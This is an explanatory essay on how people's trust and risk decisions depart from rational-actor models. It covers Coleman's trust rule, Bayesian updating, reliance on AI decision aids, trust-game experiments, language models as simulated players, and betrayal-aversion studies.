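# How people's trust and risk judgements depart from rational-actor models in decision support

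## The rational-actor model of trust, risk and advice

The rational-actor model is a simplified account of how people make decisions. In the model, a person cares about her own gains, assigns a probability to each possible outcome, and picks the option with the highest average gain. Economists built much of their discipline on it, and after the Second World War it spread well beyond questions of money. *Trust versus Rationality*, by Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, mentions applications to voting, staying married, crime and drug use. The model is also relevant to courts, hospitals and banks, which now often give someone a machine's prediction and leave the decision to that person. Whoever sets this up has to assume something about how the person will use the prediction.

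Since the 1970s, experimenters have found many situations in which people depart from the model, and the part they depart from varies.

### Three assumptions

DellaVigna (2009), in *Psychology and Economics*, wrote the standard model as one equation. Leaving out its treatment of time, a person chooses the action x that makes the sum of

p(s) × U(x, s)

as large as possible. Here s stands for a way the world might turn out, p(s) for its probability, and U, the utility function, for how much the person values the result.

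Under *selfish payoffs*, U depends only on what she gets. Under *expected utility*, she multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the products, and takes the action with the highest total. Under *Bayesian beliefs*, the probabilities p are subjective, meaning they are her own degrees of belief on a scale from 0 to 1, and she revises them on new evidence using a fixed formula, Bayes' rule.

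Writers on trust often equate rationality with self-interest. Dunning and colleagues, for instance, use "rational actor" for someone who acts overwhelmingly out of material self-interest. Philosophers tend to keep the two separate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* treats rationality as a matter of how beliefs and desires fit together and leaves aside which desires a person ought to have, so on that view an altruistic person can be as rational as a selfish one.

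Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, tested whether generous people make consistent choices, using the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP). They gave 176 economics students tokens to divide with an anonymous stranger and varied the exchange rate, so that a token might be worth three points to the student and one to the stranger, or the reverse. A student fails the test if she picks one split when she could have had another, and later picks the other when she could have had the first with something to spare, because no stable ranking of outcomes explains both choices. Eighteen students failed in this or a similar way, but all except three did so by such small margins that Andreoni and Miller could describe over 98 percent of the group as maximising some utility function. By comparison, simulated students who chose at random failed the eight-decision version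 78 percent of the time. Only 40 of the real students were perfectly selfish, while 25 always equalised the two payoffs and 11 gave the tokens to whoever would get more points from them.

People can also be selfish and have poor judgement. DellaVigna reviews evidence of the gambler's fallacy among lottery players, the belief that a number which has just come up is less likely to come up again. Someone who plays only for her own gain and avoids last week's winning numbers is selfish but has wrong beliefs. A person who knows the odds and cares only about her own money can still violate expected utility, for example by giving a change from 99 percent to certainty far more weight than a change from 50 to 51 percent. Prospect theory, the best-known descriptive rival to expected utility, allows for this pattern.

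Expected utility is a normative theory of how people should choose, but classical economists often used it as a descriptive theory of how people do choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* draws this distinction at the outset. An experiment can be evidence against the descriptive theory without undermining the normative one.

### When to place trust

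To trust someone is to make oneself vulnerable to that person's choice. The one who does so is the trustor, and the one who can honour or betray the trust is the trustee. The sociologist James Coleman, in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, analysed the trustor's decision as a bet. She stands to gain G if the trustee honours her trust and to lose L if he betrays it, and she puts the probability that he will honour it at p. Compared with walking away, trusting pays on average when

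p × G > (1 − p) × L.

Dividing both sides by (1 − p) × G gives the rule in its usual form:

p/(1 − p) > L/G.

The left side is the odds that the trustee will honour the trust. The right side is what the trustor could lose relative to what she could win.

Dunning and colleagues use a game in which the trustor can keep 5 dollars or give them to a stranger. If she hands them over, they become 20 dollars, and the stranger either returns 10 or keeps everything. She started with 5 dollars, so her possible gain (G) is 5 and her possible loss (L) is also 5. L/G is therefore 1, and p must exceed 0.5. If the stranger could return 15 dollars instead of 10, G would be 10 and p would only have to exceed one third.

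As Furlong points out in *The Conceptualization of 'Trust' in Economic Thought*, G and L are strictly amounts of utility, not money. This matters if each extra dollar is worth less to her than the one before. Suppose her utility is the square root of the dollars she ends up with. Keeping 5 is then worth 2.24 and getting 10 is worth 3.16, so she trusts only if p is above 0.71. But if her utility depends on everything she owns and she has 10,000 dollars in the bank, a few more dollars barely change the value of the next one, and her threshold falls to 0.5001. It is therefore hard to explain much caution over five dollars with expected utility unless she treats the game as though she had no other money.

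She might also pay to check up on the stranger. Furlong gives John Humphrey and Hubert Schmitz's version of the rule, which subtracts the cost of safeguards from G. If checking costs a dollar, the threshold in the 5-dollar game rises from one half to five ninths, so the check is worth making only if it improves the odds by more than this increase.

This doesn't explain where p comes from, and much of the argument about trust depends on that. In the strict version, the trustor assumes that the stranger is selfish too. If the two will never meet again, the stranger keeps the 20 dollars, so p is 0 and she never trusts. A looser version lets p be whatever she believes it is, which may be high if she lives among people who mostly keep their word. An experimenter who sees people hand over money to strangers has refuted the strict version, but to test the looser one, he has to ask them what p they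 had in mind.

### Revising a probability

Say the trustor starts at p = 0.4, below the threshold, and a mutual acquaintance offers an opinion of the stranger. Bayes' rule is simplest in odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing this evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Suppose the acquaintance vouches for 80 percent of the people who would honour trust and for 30 percent of those who would betray it. The trustor's prior odds are 0.4 to 0.6, or 2 to 3. If the acquaintance vouches, the ratio is 8/3 and the new odds are 16 to 9, so p is 0.64 and she should hand over the money. If the acquaintance declines to vouch, the ratio is 2/7 and p drops to 0.16.

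People often get this calculation wrong, including people who need it at work. In a problem that David Eddy put to physicians, 1 percent of women have breast cancer, and a mammogram is positive for 80 percent of those who have it and 9.6 percent of those who do not. After a positive result, the probability of cancer is 7.8 percent. Most of the physicians answered 70 to 80 percent. However, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025) found in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* that people revise their beliefs too much on weak evidence and too little on strong evidence, in betting markets as well as in experiments. They explain this by saying that people know which way to revise but are unsure how far.

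### Why free information cannot hurt an ideal Bayesian

The acquaintance's opinion is worth having even before the trustor knows what it will be. Without it, she keeps her 5 dollars. With it, there is a one-half chance that the acquaintance vouches, and the trustor then hands over the money and expects 6.40 dollars back. Otherwise she keeps her 5 dollars, so her expected payoff with the opinion is 5.70 dollars.

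The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this holds in general, since free evidence can never lower the expected utility of an ideal Bayesian. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds an earlier version of the idea in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a Warsaw logician, and Frank Ramsey had left another in an unpublished note. The proof, which Skyrms sets out in *The Value of Knowledge*, compares deciding before and after seeing the evidence. Someone who decides without looking has to pick one action to cover every possible result, while someone who looks first can pick the best action for each. Looking first cannot be worse on average, because she can still take the action she would have taken without looking, and it is better if at least one possible result would change her mind.

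This is true only on average. In the example, there is an 18 percent chance that the acquaintance vouches for a cheat, in which case the trustor loses 5 dollars she would otherwise have kept.

The theorem also has conditions. Skyrms notes that the inquiry must not change what is being studied, as happens when someone lights a match to check that it is dry. The person must also revise her beliefs by Bayes' rule, choose the best action afterwards, and be certain in advance that she will do both. According to *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025), the guarantee can fail in games, where a person's actions may change the probabilities of the states she is uncertain about. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the guarantee does not extend to people whose probabilities are vague instead of single numbers.

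Within those limits, free advice from a machine is harmless in theory, even if the machine is poor, because an ideal Bayesian knows how poor it is and discounts its advice accordingly. Real users may not. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) splits the effect of AI advice into the value of what the machine adds to the person's own knowledge and a penalty for using the advice badly. Advice hurts when the penalty exceeds that value.

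Correlation neglect is the mistake of treating a program's advice as fresh evidence when it rests partly on things the person has already seen. Suppose a doctor puts the odds of a disease at 1 to 4. A blood test with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises the odds to 3 to 4, or a probability of 43 percent. A program whose only input is the same blood test then reports in favour of the disease. Her estimate should stay at 43 percent. If she multiplies by 3 again, she arrives at odds of 9 to 4, or 69 percent, and may treat a patient she would otherwise have left untreated.

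Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, show that advice can worsen even a perfect Bayesian's decisions if gathering more information takes effort. In their example, a doctor decides whether to treat a patient who has one of three conditions. Treatment is worth 3 in a severe case, 1 in a low-risk case, and −3 in a case where the patient should not have it. Without advice, the doctor orders tests before she decides. Advice can make her certain enough that another test no longer seems worth the effort, so she stops testing, and on average her final decisions get worse. This is consistent with Good's result because Chen and colleagues score only the decision and ignore the effort she saves. They also prove that the harm cannot arise when there are only two possible conditions.

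### Decision support and the human in the loop

A decision-support system gives a person a prediction, a score or a recommendation and leaves the decision to her. Engineers and lawyers say there is a human in the loop when a person must make, approve or be able to stop a decision that a machine informs. She overrides the machine when she departs from its recommendation.

Trust is an attitude towards a person or system, and reliance is the observable act of depending on it. A nurse may distrust a dosing program but follow it anyway because she has no time to do otherwise. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of research on AI advice, found that measures of trust are a poor guide to whether people rely on the advice when they should. Calibration is how closely someone's reliance on a source matches the source's reliability. Over-reliance means accepting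 wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice.

Calibration does not mean copying the percentage, as an example can show. The example uses a formula from *Beyond AI advice* (2026) for the accuracy of a person who may accept or reject a machine's recommendations. In 100 yes-or-no cases, a doctor is right in 70 and a program is right in 80, and their errors are independent.

| | Program right | Program wrong |
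|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 56 | 14 |
| Doctor wrong | 24 | 6 |

Only the 38 disagreements matter, since advice that matches her own judgement changes nothing. If she always follows the program she scores 80, the same as the program alone. If she always overrides it she scores 70. If she follows it in a random 80 percent of disagreements because it is right 80 percent of the time, she scores 78. To improve on the program's score she has to decide more than 24 of the 38 correctly, which requires telling good advice from bad. The trust inequality gives her a starting point. The odds are 24 to 14 that the program is right in a disagreement, so with equal stakes on both sides she should follow it unless something about the particular case gives her reason to doubt it.

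*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) measures reliance as how often a person adopts the machine's answer when the two disagree. It then compares the person with an ideal decision-maker who adopts the machine's answer equally often but chooses well when to do so. Because the rates are the same, any gap in performance comes from the person adopting the machine's answer in the wrong cases.

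The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and people debating autonomous weapons speak of "meaningful human control". Such rules protect people only if the human overseers catch more errors than they introduce, and the evidence is not encouraging. Meyer (2024), in *Doing AI*, reports a fairly consistent finding that a person using a decision aid does no better than the better of the two alone. He also cites a review of clinical systems in which practitioners used the available support on only 34.2 percent of occasions.

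The right design fix depends on which assumption of the rational-actor model has failed. For example, a doctor may count a blood test twice, once in her own judgement and again when she weighs advice from a program that already used it. She needs to know which data the program used. A bonus for accuracy would probably change little, because she already wants the right answer.

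## The trust game: sending money to a stranger

Economists usually measure trust by having one person send money to a stranger, who then decides how much to send back. *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995) introduced this as the investment game, which most researchers now call the trust game. The 5-dollar game described earlier is a simplified version of it.

Two players who never meet each receive 10 dollars. The trustor sends some amount x, from nothing to all 10 dollars, and the experimenter triples it. The trustee then sends back any part y of the tripled money, and the game is over. The trustor finishes with

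10 − x + y

and the trustee with

10 + 3x − y.

If she sends everything and he returns half of the 30 dollars, she has 15 and he has 25. If she sends nothing, they have 10 each. She breaks even when he returns a third of what he receives.

Economists derive the selfish prediction by backward induction, working out the last move first. Each dollar the trustee returns costs him a dollar, so a selfish trustee sets y to 0 whatever x was. A trustor who knows this expects to finish with 10 − x, so she does best by sending nothing. The prediction assumes that both players are selfish and that the trustor knows the trustee is.

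Outside the laboratory, a selfish trustee might still repay to protect his reputation, to honour a contract or to avoid revenge. Berg and colleagues designed their experiment to remove these motives. Each pair played once, and the procedure was double-blind, so not even the experimenters could tell who had sent what.

Even so, 30 of the 32 trustors sent money, according to EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, an online summary of the experiment. The average was 5.16 dollars, and five people sent all 10. Among the 28 trustees whose trustor had sent more than a dollar, 12 returned a dollar or nothing, and another 12 returned more than the trustor had sent. Trustors who sent 5 dollars got back 7.17 on average, and those who sent 10 got back 10.20. Overall, trustors lost about 50 cents on average. The selfish model was therefore wrong about nearly every trustor, though it was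 close to right about two in five of these trustees.

Berg and colleagues tested whether the trustors had failed to notice that a stranger could keep everything. They gave 28 new pairs a report of what the first 32 pairs had done, including the trustees who returned nothing. The new trustors sent slightly more, $5.36 on average, although the increase could have been due to chance. They got back an average of $6.46, a profit of $1.10.

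Johnson and Mislin (2011), in *Trust games*, pooled 162 replications of the experiment with more than 23,000 players. Trustors typically send about half of their money, according to a summary in *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan, 2025). They send less when payment depends on chance or the trustee is simulated, and less in Africa than in North America. Trustees return a smaller share if they are students, if they play both roles, or if the experimenter multiplies the money by less. The double-blind procedure made no significant difference in *Trust games*, which suggests that trustors are not mainly trying to impress the experimenter.

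In *Cultures of Kindness*, an earlier analysis of 84 games, Johnson and Mislin attributed about 40 percent of the variation in trust and 30 percent of the variation in trustworthiness to differences in procedure. Anyone comparing two countries' results should first check that the experimenters ran the game the same way.

### Trusting at bad odds

These results refute the strict version of the model but not the looser one, in which the trustor can expect repayment. *Outcomes and expectations in dilemmas of trust* calls the looser version a modified game-theoretic account. It fits the experiments so far, since many people send money because they expect strangers to reciprocate.

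Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning tested the looser version in two studies published in 2009, using the 5-dollar game. They asked each player how likely the trustee was to repay. They also asked for the player's minimum acceptable probability, the lowest chance of winning at which she would stake 5 dollars to end up with 10. A player should trust if her estimate of the chance of repayment is at least as high as her minimum.

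| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance of repayment that players expected | 45% | 59% |
| Average chance of winning they demanded for the bet | 62% | 75% |
| Share who should have trusted, by their own answers | 30% | 30% |
| Share who did trust | 64% | 56% |
| Share of trustees who chose to repay | 79% | 90% |

About twice as many players handed over their money as their own estimates of repayment justified. Players also greatly underestimated how many trustees would repay. At the actual repayment rates, handing over $5 returned an average of $7.90 in the first study and $9 in the second, so players who kept their money ended up with less on average than those who handed it over.

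The 30 percent figure depends on the odds players said they would want in a bet, and their answers were cautious for such a small sum. Someone who only wanted to maximise her average winnings would accept any odds above 50 percent. By that standard, the average player in the first study should still have kept her money, but the average player in the second, who expected repayment 59 percent of the time, was right to send it.

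A direct comparison between trusting and betting avoids this problem. Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2012), in *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness*, told players that their chance of meeting a trustworthy person was either 46 or 80 percent, and also offered them a lottery. At 46 percent, 54 percent of players trusted the stranger but only 29 percent took the lottery, according to Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, who later used the experiment as a benchmark. The players knew the odds in both cases, so optimism about strangers cannot explain the difference. (Experiments on betrayal aversion, the subject of the next section, point the other way.)

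A general taste for risk does not seem to explain trust either, though the evidence is mixed. *Trust Games and Beyond* (Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi, 2019) describes a study by Houser and colleagues in which people's risk attitudes predicted what they did when known odds replaced the trustee, but not whether they trusted a real one. Fairley and colleagues found that risk attitudes did predict trust when measured with a version of the trust game in which players knew how many of four possible trustees would repay.

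### Trust as an obligation

Dunning and colleagues think people hand over the money largely because they feel they ought to. In their view, keeping the 5 dollars amounts to telling the stranger he is probably dishonest, and most people are reluctant to say that even to someone they will never meet.

In their most direct test, some players faced a stranger who would choose whether to repay, and others faced one who had to flip a coin. The coin slightly improved the odds of repayment, yet the share of players who trusted fell from 67 to 44 percent. Refusing to depend on a coin implies no judgement of anyone's character, and players rated keeping the money as less rude and disrespectful when a coin would decide. This difference in ratings statistically accounted for the drop in trust.

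People seem to feel a similar pressure when they receive advice. Dunning and colleagues cite research by Sah and others on financial advisers who disclose a conflict of interest. The disclosure can make the advice harder to reject, rather than easier as it should, because saying no now implies that the adviser is corrupt. Software has no character to insult, so this pressure should be weaker when the advice comes from a program, although a user might still be reluctant to offend a colleague who passes it on.

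The researchers also presented the same payoffs in two forms. In the first, both players got 5 dollars if the participant refused to trust her partner. If she trusted him and he honoured that trust, they got 10 each, and if he betrayed her, she got nothing and he got 15. The second looked like a prisoner's dilemma, the standard game about whether two people will cooperate. Both players moved at once for the same sums, the participant choosing "Up" or "Down" and the partner "Left" or "Right". In two unpublished studies with 121 and 97 students, 63 and 56 percent trusted in the first version, but only 31 and 36 percent cooperated in the second. When the researchers explained afterwards that the two games were largely equivalent, many students looked puzzled and went back through their questionnaires.

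Some of this gap comes from beliefs about the partner. Students in the second study put the chance of a cooperative partner at 49 percent in the trust game and 34 percent in the other, which might explain much of the 20-point difference in their behaviour. But in the first study, expectations differed by only 5 points (44 and 39 percent), while behaviour differed by 32. Dunning and colleagues acknowledge that their second game is not a true prisoner's dilemma, because a player who expects her partner to cooperate earns more by cooperating too.

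Separate groups of online respondents associated the prisoner's dilemma with poker, chess and roulette, and the trust game more with doing someone a favour, helping a colleague or giving a birthday present.

In a 2014 set of studies, the best predictor of trust was agitation, meaning how much more tense, anxious or guilty a player expected to feel if she withheld the money than if she gave it. Agitation explained 13 percent of the variation in who trusted, compared with 9 percent for expected repayment, 6 percent for the pleasant feeling of having given, and 0.3 percent for tolerance for risk. When the gamble was on a coin, people felt more agitated about taking the risk than about declining it. These are correlations, and even agitation leaves most of the variation unexplained. Dunning and colleagues take the feeling as a sign that a social norm is at work, but do not claim that it causes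 the trust.

Among players who trusted in the 2014 studies, 41 percent said that they did not want to or were ambivalent, while only 18 percent said that they *should* not or were ambivalent about whether they should. People took "should" to mean the logical choice when asked about a coin flip, but the polite choice when asked about the trust game. Dunning, Fetchenhauer and Schloesser (2020) argue in *Obligation at zero acquaintance* that such obligations help strangers cooperate before they have any relationship to protect.

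### Other explanations

Some trustors may simply be generous. Every dollar sent becomes three or four, so an altruist might send money without expecting any back. James Cox measured this generosity with a dictator game, in which the second player cannot return any of the tripled money. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi report that people sent $3.63 on average in this game and $5.97 in the ordinary trust game, so generosity could account for about three fifths of what trustors send. Chaudhuri and Gangadharan found a smaller share, with $1.35 sent in the dictator game and $4.33 in the trust game. The difference between the two amounts was larger for trustors who expected to get more back, which supports the looser rational model.

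Altruism explains the 5-dollar results less well. In the coin-flip test, the money still quadruples and the trustee still ends up with 10 or 20 dollars, so an altruist has as much reason to hand it over as before. Yet the share of people who did so fell by 23 points, to 44 percent, some of whom may well have been altruists.

Dunning and colleagues also offered people a bet in which a win paid 10 dollars each to the player and someone else, and it was no more popular than an ordinary bet. This would be a weaker test on its own, because the other person gains only if the bet succeeds, whereas a trustee gains either way.

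Inequality aversion, a dislike of gaps between one's own payoff and other people's, can raise or lower trust. Suppose each dollar of difference, ahead or behind, bothers the trustor as much as losing 60 cents. If she keeps her 5 dollars while the trustee has nothing, she values the result at 2. Repayment leaves both with 10 dollars, which she values at 10, and betrayal leaves her 20 dollars behind, which she values at −12. She should then trust only if the probability of repayment is above 0.64, compared with 0.5 for a selfish player. If the trustee also starts with 5 dollars, keeping the money no longer creates a gap, and her threshold rises to 0.91. Trust should therefore fall sharply, but Dunning and colleagues report that it did not fall when they ran this version.

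Dunning and colleagues found that players trusted just as often when nobody could see their decision, although trustees repaid less often. Players trusted less often when the money was imaginary. If they were trying to look good, they should have trusted less in private and more when the choice was hypothetical, since saying yes would risk no real money.

Habit is harder to rule out. In daily life, people meet again and hear about each other, so a general readiness to trust often benefits them, and they may bring it into the laboratory without thinking. In *Heuristic Trust*, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2025) defend a view of this kind. They argue that a trustor usually cannot know p and has to rely on rules of thumb, such as asking what she would do in the trustee's place and assuming he would do the same. Some forms of cooperation may be so ingrained that they come to mind first. In one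 of their experiments, mentally tired players tended to leave the money where it started, so they trusted less when it started with them and more when it started with the trustee.

Krueger and colleagues also doubt that trust can be a general social norm, because consistent trustors would be easy to exploit and people do not punish those who refuse to trust. They accept that people regard trustors as more moral, and they leave open whether pressure from norms makes people trust too much. Dunning's group could reply that guilt can enforce a norm without outside punishment, and that their norm is narrower, since it only forbids casting doubt on someone's character. They could also point to the players who were told the odds were 46 percent and still preferred the stranger to the lottery, a preference that is hard to explain by their not knowing p.

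Habit might also explain the coin-flip result, because a habit of trusting people might not operate when a coin decides. The players who trusted without wanting to are better evidence for obligation, since a habit need not feel like a duty. But habit and obligation may be different stages of the same thing. Dunning and colleagues compare the norm to the order of adjectives in English, which native speakers follow without being able to state the rule.

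Confusion is a weaker explanation for why trustors send money. Trustors who had read how the first 32 pairs behaved sent as much as those who had not, and the amounts also did not fall when other experimenters used a questionnaire to prompt strategic reasoning. The players in the 2009 studies were hardly naive about strangers, since they greatly underestimated how trustworthy strangers were. A defender of the rational model could still argue that students who miss the similarity between two games with the same payoffs are confused in some sense.

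Players often explain their trust by saying "It's only $5." Yet some of them had just refused to gamble the same $5 on a lottery, and when the researchers pointed this out, they had no answer. Low stakes cannot explain why people treat the two risks differently. The low stakes may still limit how far the results apply, since someone who hands over $5 to avoid seeming rude might not hand over a month's wages.

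### Fitting obligation into a rational model

An economist can answer much of this by giving the trustor a richer utility function. Let nothing be worth 0 to her and 10 dollars be worth 1. The average player in the first 2009 study wanted a 62 percent chance before she would bet, so keeping 5 dollars must be worth 0.62. Now let g stand for the discomfort of refusing a stranger. She should trust when

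p > 0.62 − g.

She put p at 0.45, so she trusts if g is more than 0.17. For the average player in the second study, the threshold is 0.75 − 0.59, or 0.16. This is a rough calculation from averages, but it suggests that a fairly small amount of guilt, worth about a sixth of the value of 10 dollars, would make trust rational in both studies.

This model drops the assumption of selfish payoffs and also departs from the usual social-preference models, such as altruism and inequality aversion. In those models, utility depends on who ends up with what. Here it has to depend on the act of refusing, because g, the discomfort of refusing, must be smaller when a coin decides, even though the possible outcomes are the same. The discomfort must also be smaller when the same payoffs look like a prisoner's dilemma. If economists infer g from the choices they want to explain, no choice can count against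 the model. To make it testable, they could measure the discomfort separately, or vary the cost of trusting and check that people's choices stay consistent, as Andreoni and Miller did for generosity.

Dunning and colleagues resist calling this a preference, since many players trust without wanting to. The dispute is partly about words, because economists can say that someone prefers going to the dentist to having a toothache without meaning that she enjoys it. The distinction still matters in practice, because a trustor who is calculating her gains should respond most to better odds, while one who feels obliged may respond more to being given a polite way to refuse.

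Dunning and colleagues offer their own defence, which treats the community as the rational actor. A community whose members feel obliged to trust each other will complete more profitable exchanges than one whose members wait for good odds, and children can learn the norm without learning the reason for it. The 2009 trustees repaid often enough for this to work. In another study, people who discussed the decision in a group trusted less than people deciding alone, which looks more rational but would have cost them money at those repayment rates. However, this defence requires giving up the basic assumption of rational-actor models, that each person works out what is best for herself. It would explain why the norm survives, but it cannot predict who will follow it on a given day.

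### Learning from a partner's record

People's pessimism about strangers may persist because a trustor finds out whether a stranger was honest only if she hands over her money. Krueger and colleagues point out that suspicious people therefore tend to stay suspicious, since they get no evidence that they are wrong. Trusting a stranger is partly a way to learn how strangers behave, so even a selfish person has a reason to try it if she expects to meet more strangers later.

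When the same two people play repeatedly, the trustor can learn about her partner. If both know which round is the last, selfish players should still send nothing. A selfish trustee returns nothing in the last round, so the trustor sends nothing. The trustee then has no reason to repay in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. But Xie and colleagues describe 16 pairs of human players in which the trustee usually returned more than the trustor had sent, and the ratio between the two amounts stayed fairly stable until the final round.

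*Trust learning in the repeated trust game* (2026), a meta-analysis of 68 studies with more than 8,000 participants, found that a partner's rate of repayment had by far the largest influence on how trust developed. Advance information about the partner could also affect learning, but only if it concerned the partner's morality or trustworthiness. Participants learned from a partner's behaviour in the same way whether or not the partner belonged to their own group. Bayes' rule requires people to trust a partner more when the partner repays and less when the partner doesn't, though they may still revise their trust by too much or too little.

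### Language models as players

Some social scientists now use language models as simulated subjects, which is much cheaper than paying people. Xie and colleagues tested whether this works for studying trust, using GPT-4 and several weaker models. They wrote prompts describing 53 invented people, each with a name, age, job and background, and had the models play the trustor as each person.

GPT-4 resembled human players in several ways. It sent more money when the trustee could repay than when he could not, and it trusted more often as the odds improved. When the odds were 46 percent, 72 percent of its personas trusted a person and 21 percent took an equivalent gamble, compared with 54 and 29 percent of humans. Some of the smaller models did not show these patterns. Xie and colleagues concluded that GPT-4's trust behaviour is highly aligned with that of humans.

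Removing any chance of repayment cut the average amount that people sent from 5.97 dollars to 3.63, but it cut GPT-4's from 6.90 to only 6.30. GPT-4 shifted in the same direction as people, but by about a quarter as much. A researcher who relied on GPT-4 to learn why trustors send money, one of the main questions the game is supposed to answer, might have concluded that they do so almost entirely out of generosity.

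Li and colleagues found that a model's behaviour can also depend heavily on a few words in the prompt. They had models play ten rounds against a program that always returned the same share (none, half or all) of the tripled money. When told to maximise profit, OpenAI's o1-mini kept its 10 dollars in nearly every round, even against the program that returned everything, and so earned 100 dollars out of a possible 300. It reasoned as if there were only one round, although the prompt gave the number remaining. Because it sent nothing, it could not discover that the other player would return everything, much like a person who never trusts. DeepSeek-R1, given the same instruction, tried small amounts first and earned about three quarters of the maximum. When told to seek risk, OpenAI's o3-mini sent everything in every round, even to the program that returned nothing.

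Newer models may match people more closely, but a researcher would have to check each model and each prompt against human data. Even a good match on the classic games would be weak evidence, since the models' training data probably included descriptions of those experiments. Simulated players can help researchers find unclear instructions before an experiment begins. They are much less useful for determining whether people send money out of obligation, habit or altruism, because that depends on what human players feel and believe when they send it.

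## Betrayal aversion: a risky person compared with a risky lottery

Fetchenhauer and Dunning's players trusted strangers more readily than they accepted a lottery at the same poor odds. *Trust, risk and betrayal* (Bohnet and Zeckhauser, 2004) had found the opposite, with players wanting a much better chance of success to depend on a person than on a draw from an urn. Bohnet and Zeckhauser attributed this to betrayal aversion, an extra reluctance to take a risk when the outcome depends on another person's choice rather than on chance.

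### One gamble in three versions

In every version of the experiment, the decider could take 10 dollars for sure or choose a gamble that paid her either 15 or 8. In the lottery, chance decided the outcome of the gamble, which affected nobody else's payoff. In the shared lottery, chance also decided the outcome, but a second person got 10 dollars if she took the sure payment, 15 if she won the gamble and 22 if she lost. In the trust game, the second person had the same payoffs, but if she gambled, he chose the outcome himself. He could take 15 dollars and leave her 15, or take 22 and leave her 8.

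The difference between the lottery and the shared lottery measures how much the decider cares about someone else's payoff, and the difference between the shared lottery and the trust game measures how much she minds a person, rather than chance, determining the outcome.

In all three versions, the decider stands to gain 5 dollars or lose 2. By Coleman's rule, someone who only wants to maximise her average winnings should gamble when the odds of getting 15 dollars are better than 2 to 5, which means a probability above 2/7, or about 0.286.

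Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked each decider for her minimum acceptable probability, the lowest chance of getting 15 dollars at which she would give up a sure 10 dollars. She answered without knowing the real probability. If the real probability was at least as high as her answer, she played the gamble at that probability. Otherwise, she got 10 dollars.

Under this rule, she does best to state the lowest probability she would really accept. Exaggerating might help her haggle with a seller, but here her answer has no effect on the real probability. Suppose her true minimum is 0.4. If she asks for 0.6 and the real probability is 0.5, she gets 10 dollars and misses a gamble she wanted. If she asks for 0.2 and the real probability is 0.3, she has to take a gamble she didn't want.

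In the trust game, the real probability was the share of trustees in the session who had chosen to repay. Nine of the 31 trustees (29 percent) did so. Bohnet and Zeckhauser then ran both lotteries with 29 white marbles in an urn of 100.

| | Lottery | Shared lottery | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of deciders | 25 | 29 | 31 |
| Mean answer | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Median answer | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
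| Most common answer | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.75 |

Answers in the lottery and the shared lottery did not differ significantly, so the second person's payoff seems to have mattered little on balance. The most common answer in both was almost exactly the break-even probability, which suggests that many deciders had calculated it. Trustors faced the same payoffs but required a much higher probability of a good outcome. The groups were small and all the participants were students, but the gap of 22 percentage points between the shared lottery and the trust game is too large to put down to chance.

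### The cost of betrayal

Bohnet and Zeckhauser explain the gap by adding a cost to the trustor's utility. Let 15 dollars be worth 1 to her, 8 dollars be worth 0, and the sure 10 dollars be worth s. In the shared lottery her minimum acceptable probability is simply s. In the trust game, getting 8 dollars also means that someone has betrayed her, which lowers the value of that outcome from 0 to −b. Her minimum m now has to satisfy

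m × 1 + (1 − m) × (−b) = s,

which gives

m = (s + b)/(1 + b).

Since s is less than 1, any positive b raises m. With the average answers of 0.32 for s and 0.54 for m, b is 0.48. Betrayal would then hurt her about half as much as getting 8 dollars instead of 15, which is equivalent to losing a little over three dollars if she values every dollar equally. This estimate is rough because the two averages come from different people.

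The thresholds alone cannot show that b is the right explanation. Bohnet and Zeckhauser acknowledge that a trustor might instead dislike giving up control, judging a stranger's character, or owing her winnings to someone's kindness. They favour betrayal as the explanation because in other experiments employers pay to punish workers who accept a generous wage and then shirk, behaviour that the alternatives do not predict.

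In *Betrayal Aversion* (2008), Bohnet, Greig and colleagues ran the experiment with 688 more people in five other countries and compared their answers with the original American ones.

| | Trust game | Shared lottery | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oman | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| United States | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Turkey | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Switzerland | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| China | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
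| Brazil | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| All | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.15 |

The gap was statistically significant in Oman, the United States, Turkey and, more weakly, Switzerland. Each game had only 21 to 49 deciders per country, so the results for China and Brazil are compatible with a moderate effect or none. Brazil's gap was small, although Brazilians are among the least trusting people in the world according to surveys. Bohnet and colleagues suggest that low trust there may partly reflect low expectations of other people, which a minimum acceptable probability is supposed to exclude.

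### Differences between individuals

In these experiments each person played only one version, so the results couldn't show which individuals were averse to betrayal. *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task* (Aimone, Ball and King-Casas, 2015) reports thresholds from 56 economics students who each considered both the trust game and the shared lottery. About 45 percent asked for better odds from a person than from chance, 32 percent asked for better odds from chance, and 23 percent gave the same answer twice. The average gap was only 4 points because the differences in the first two groups nearly cancelled out.

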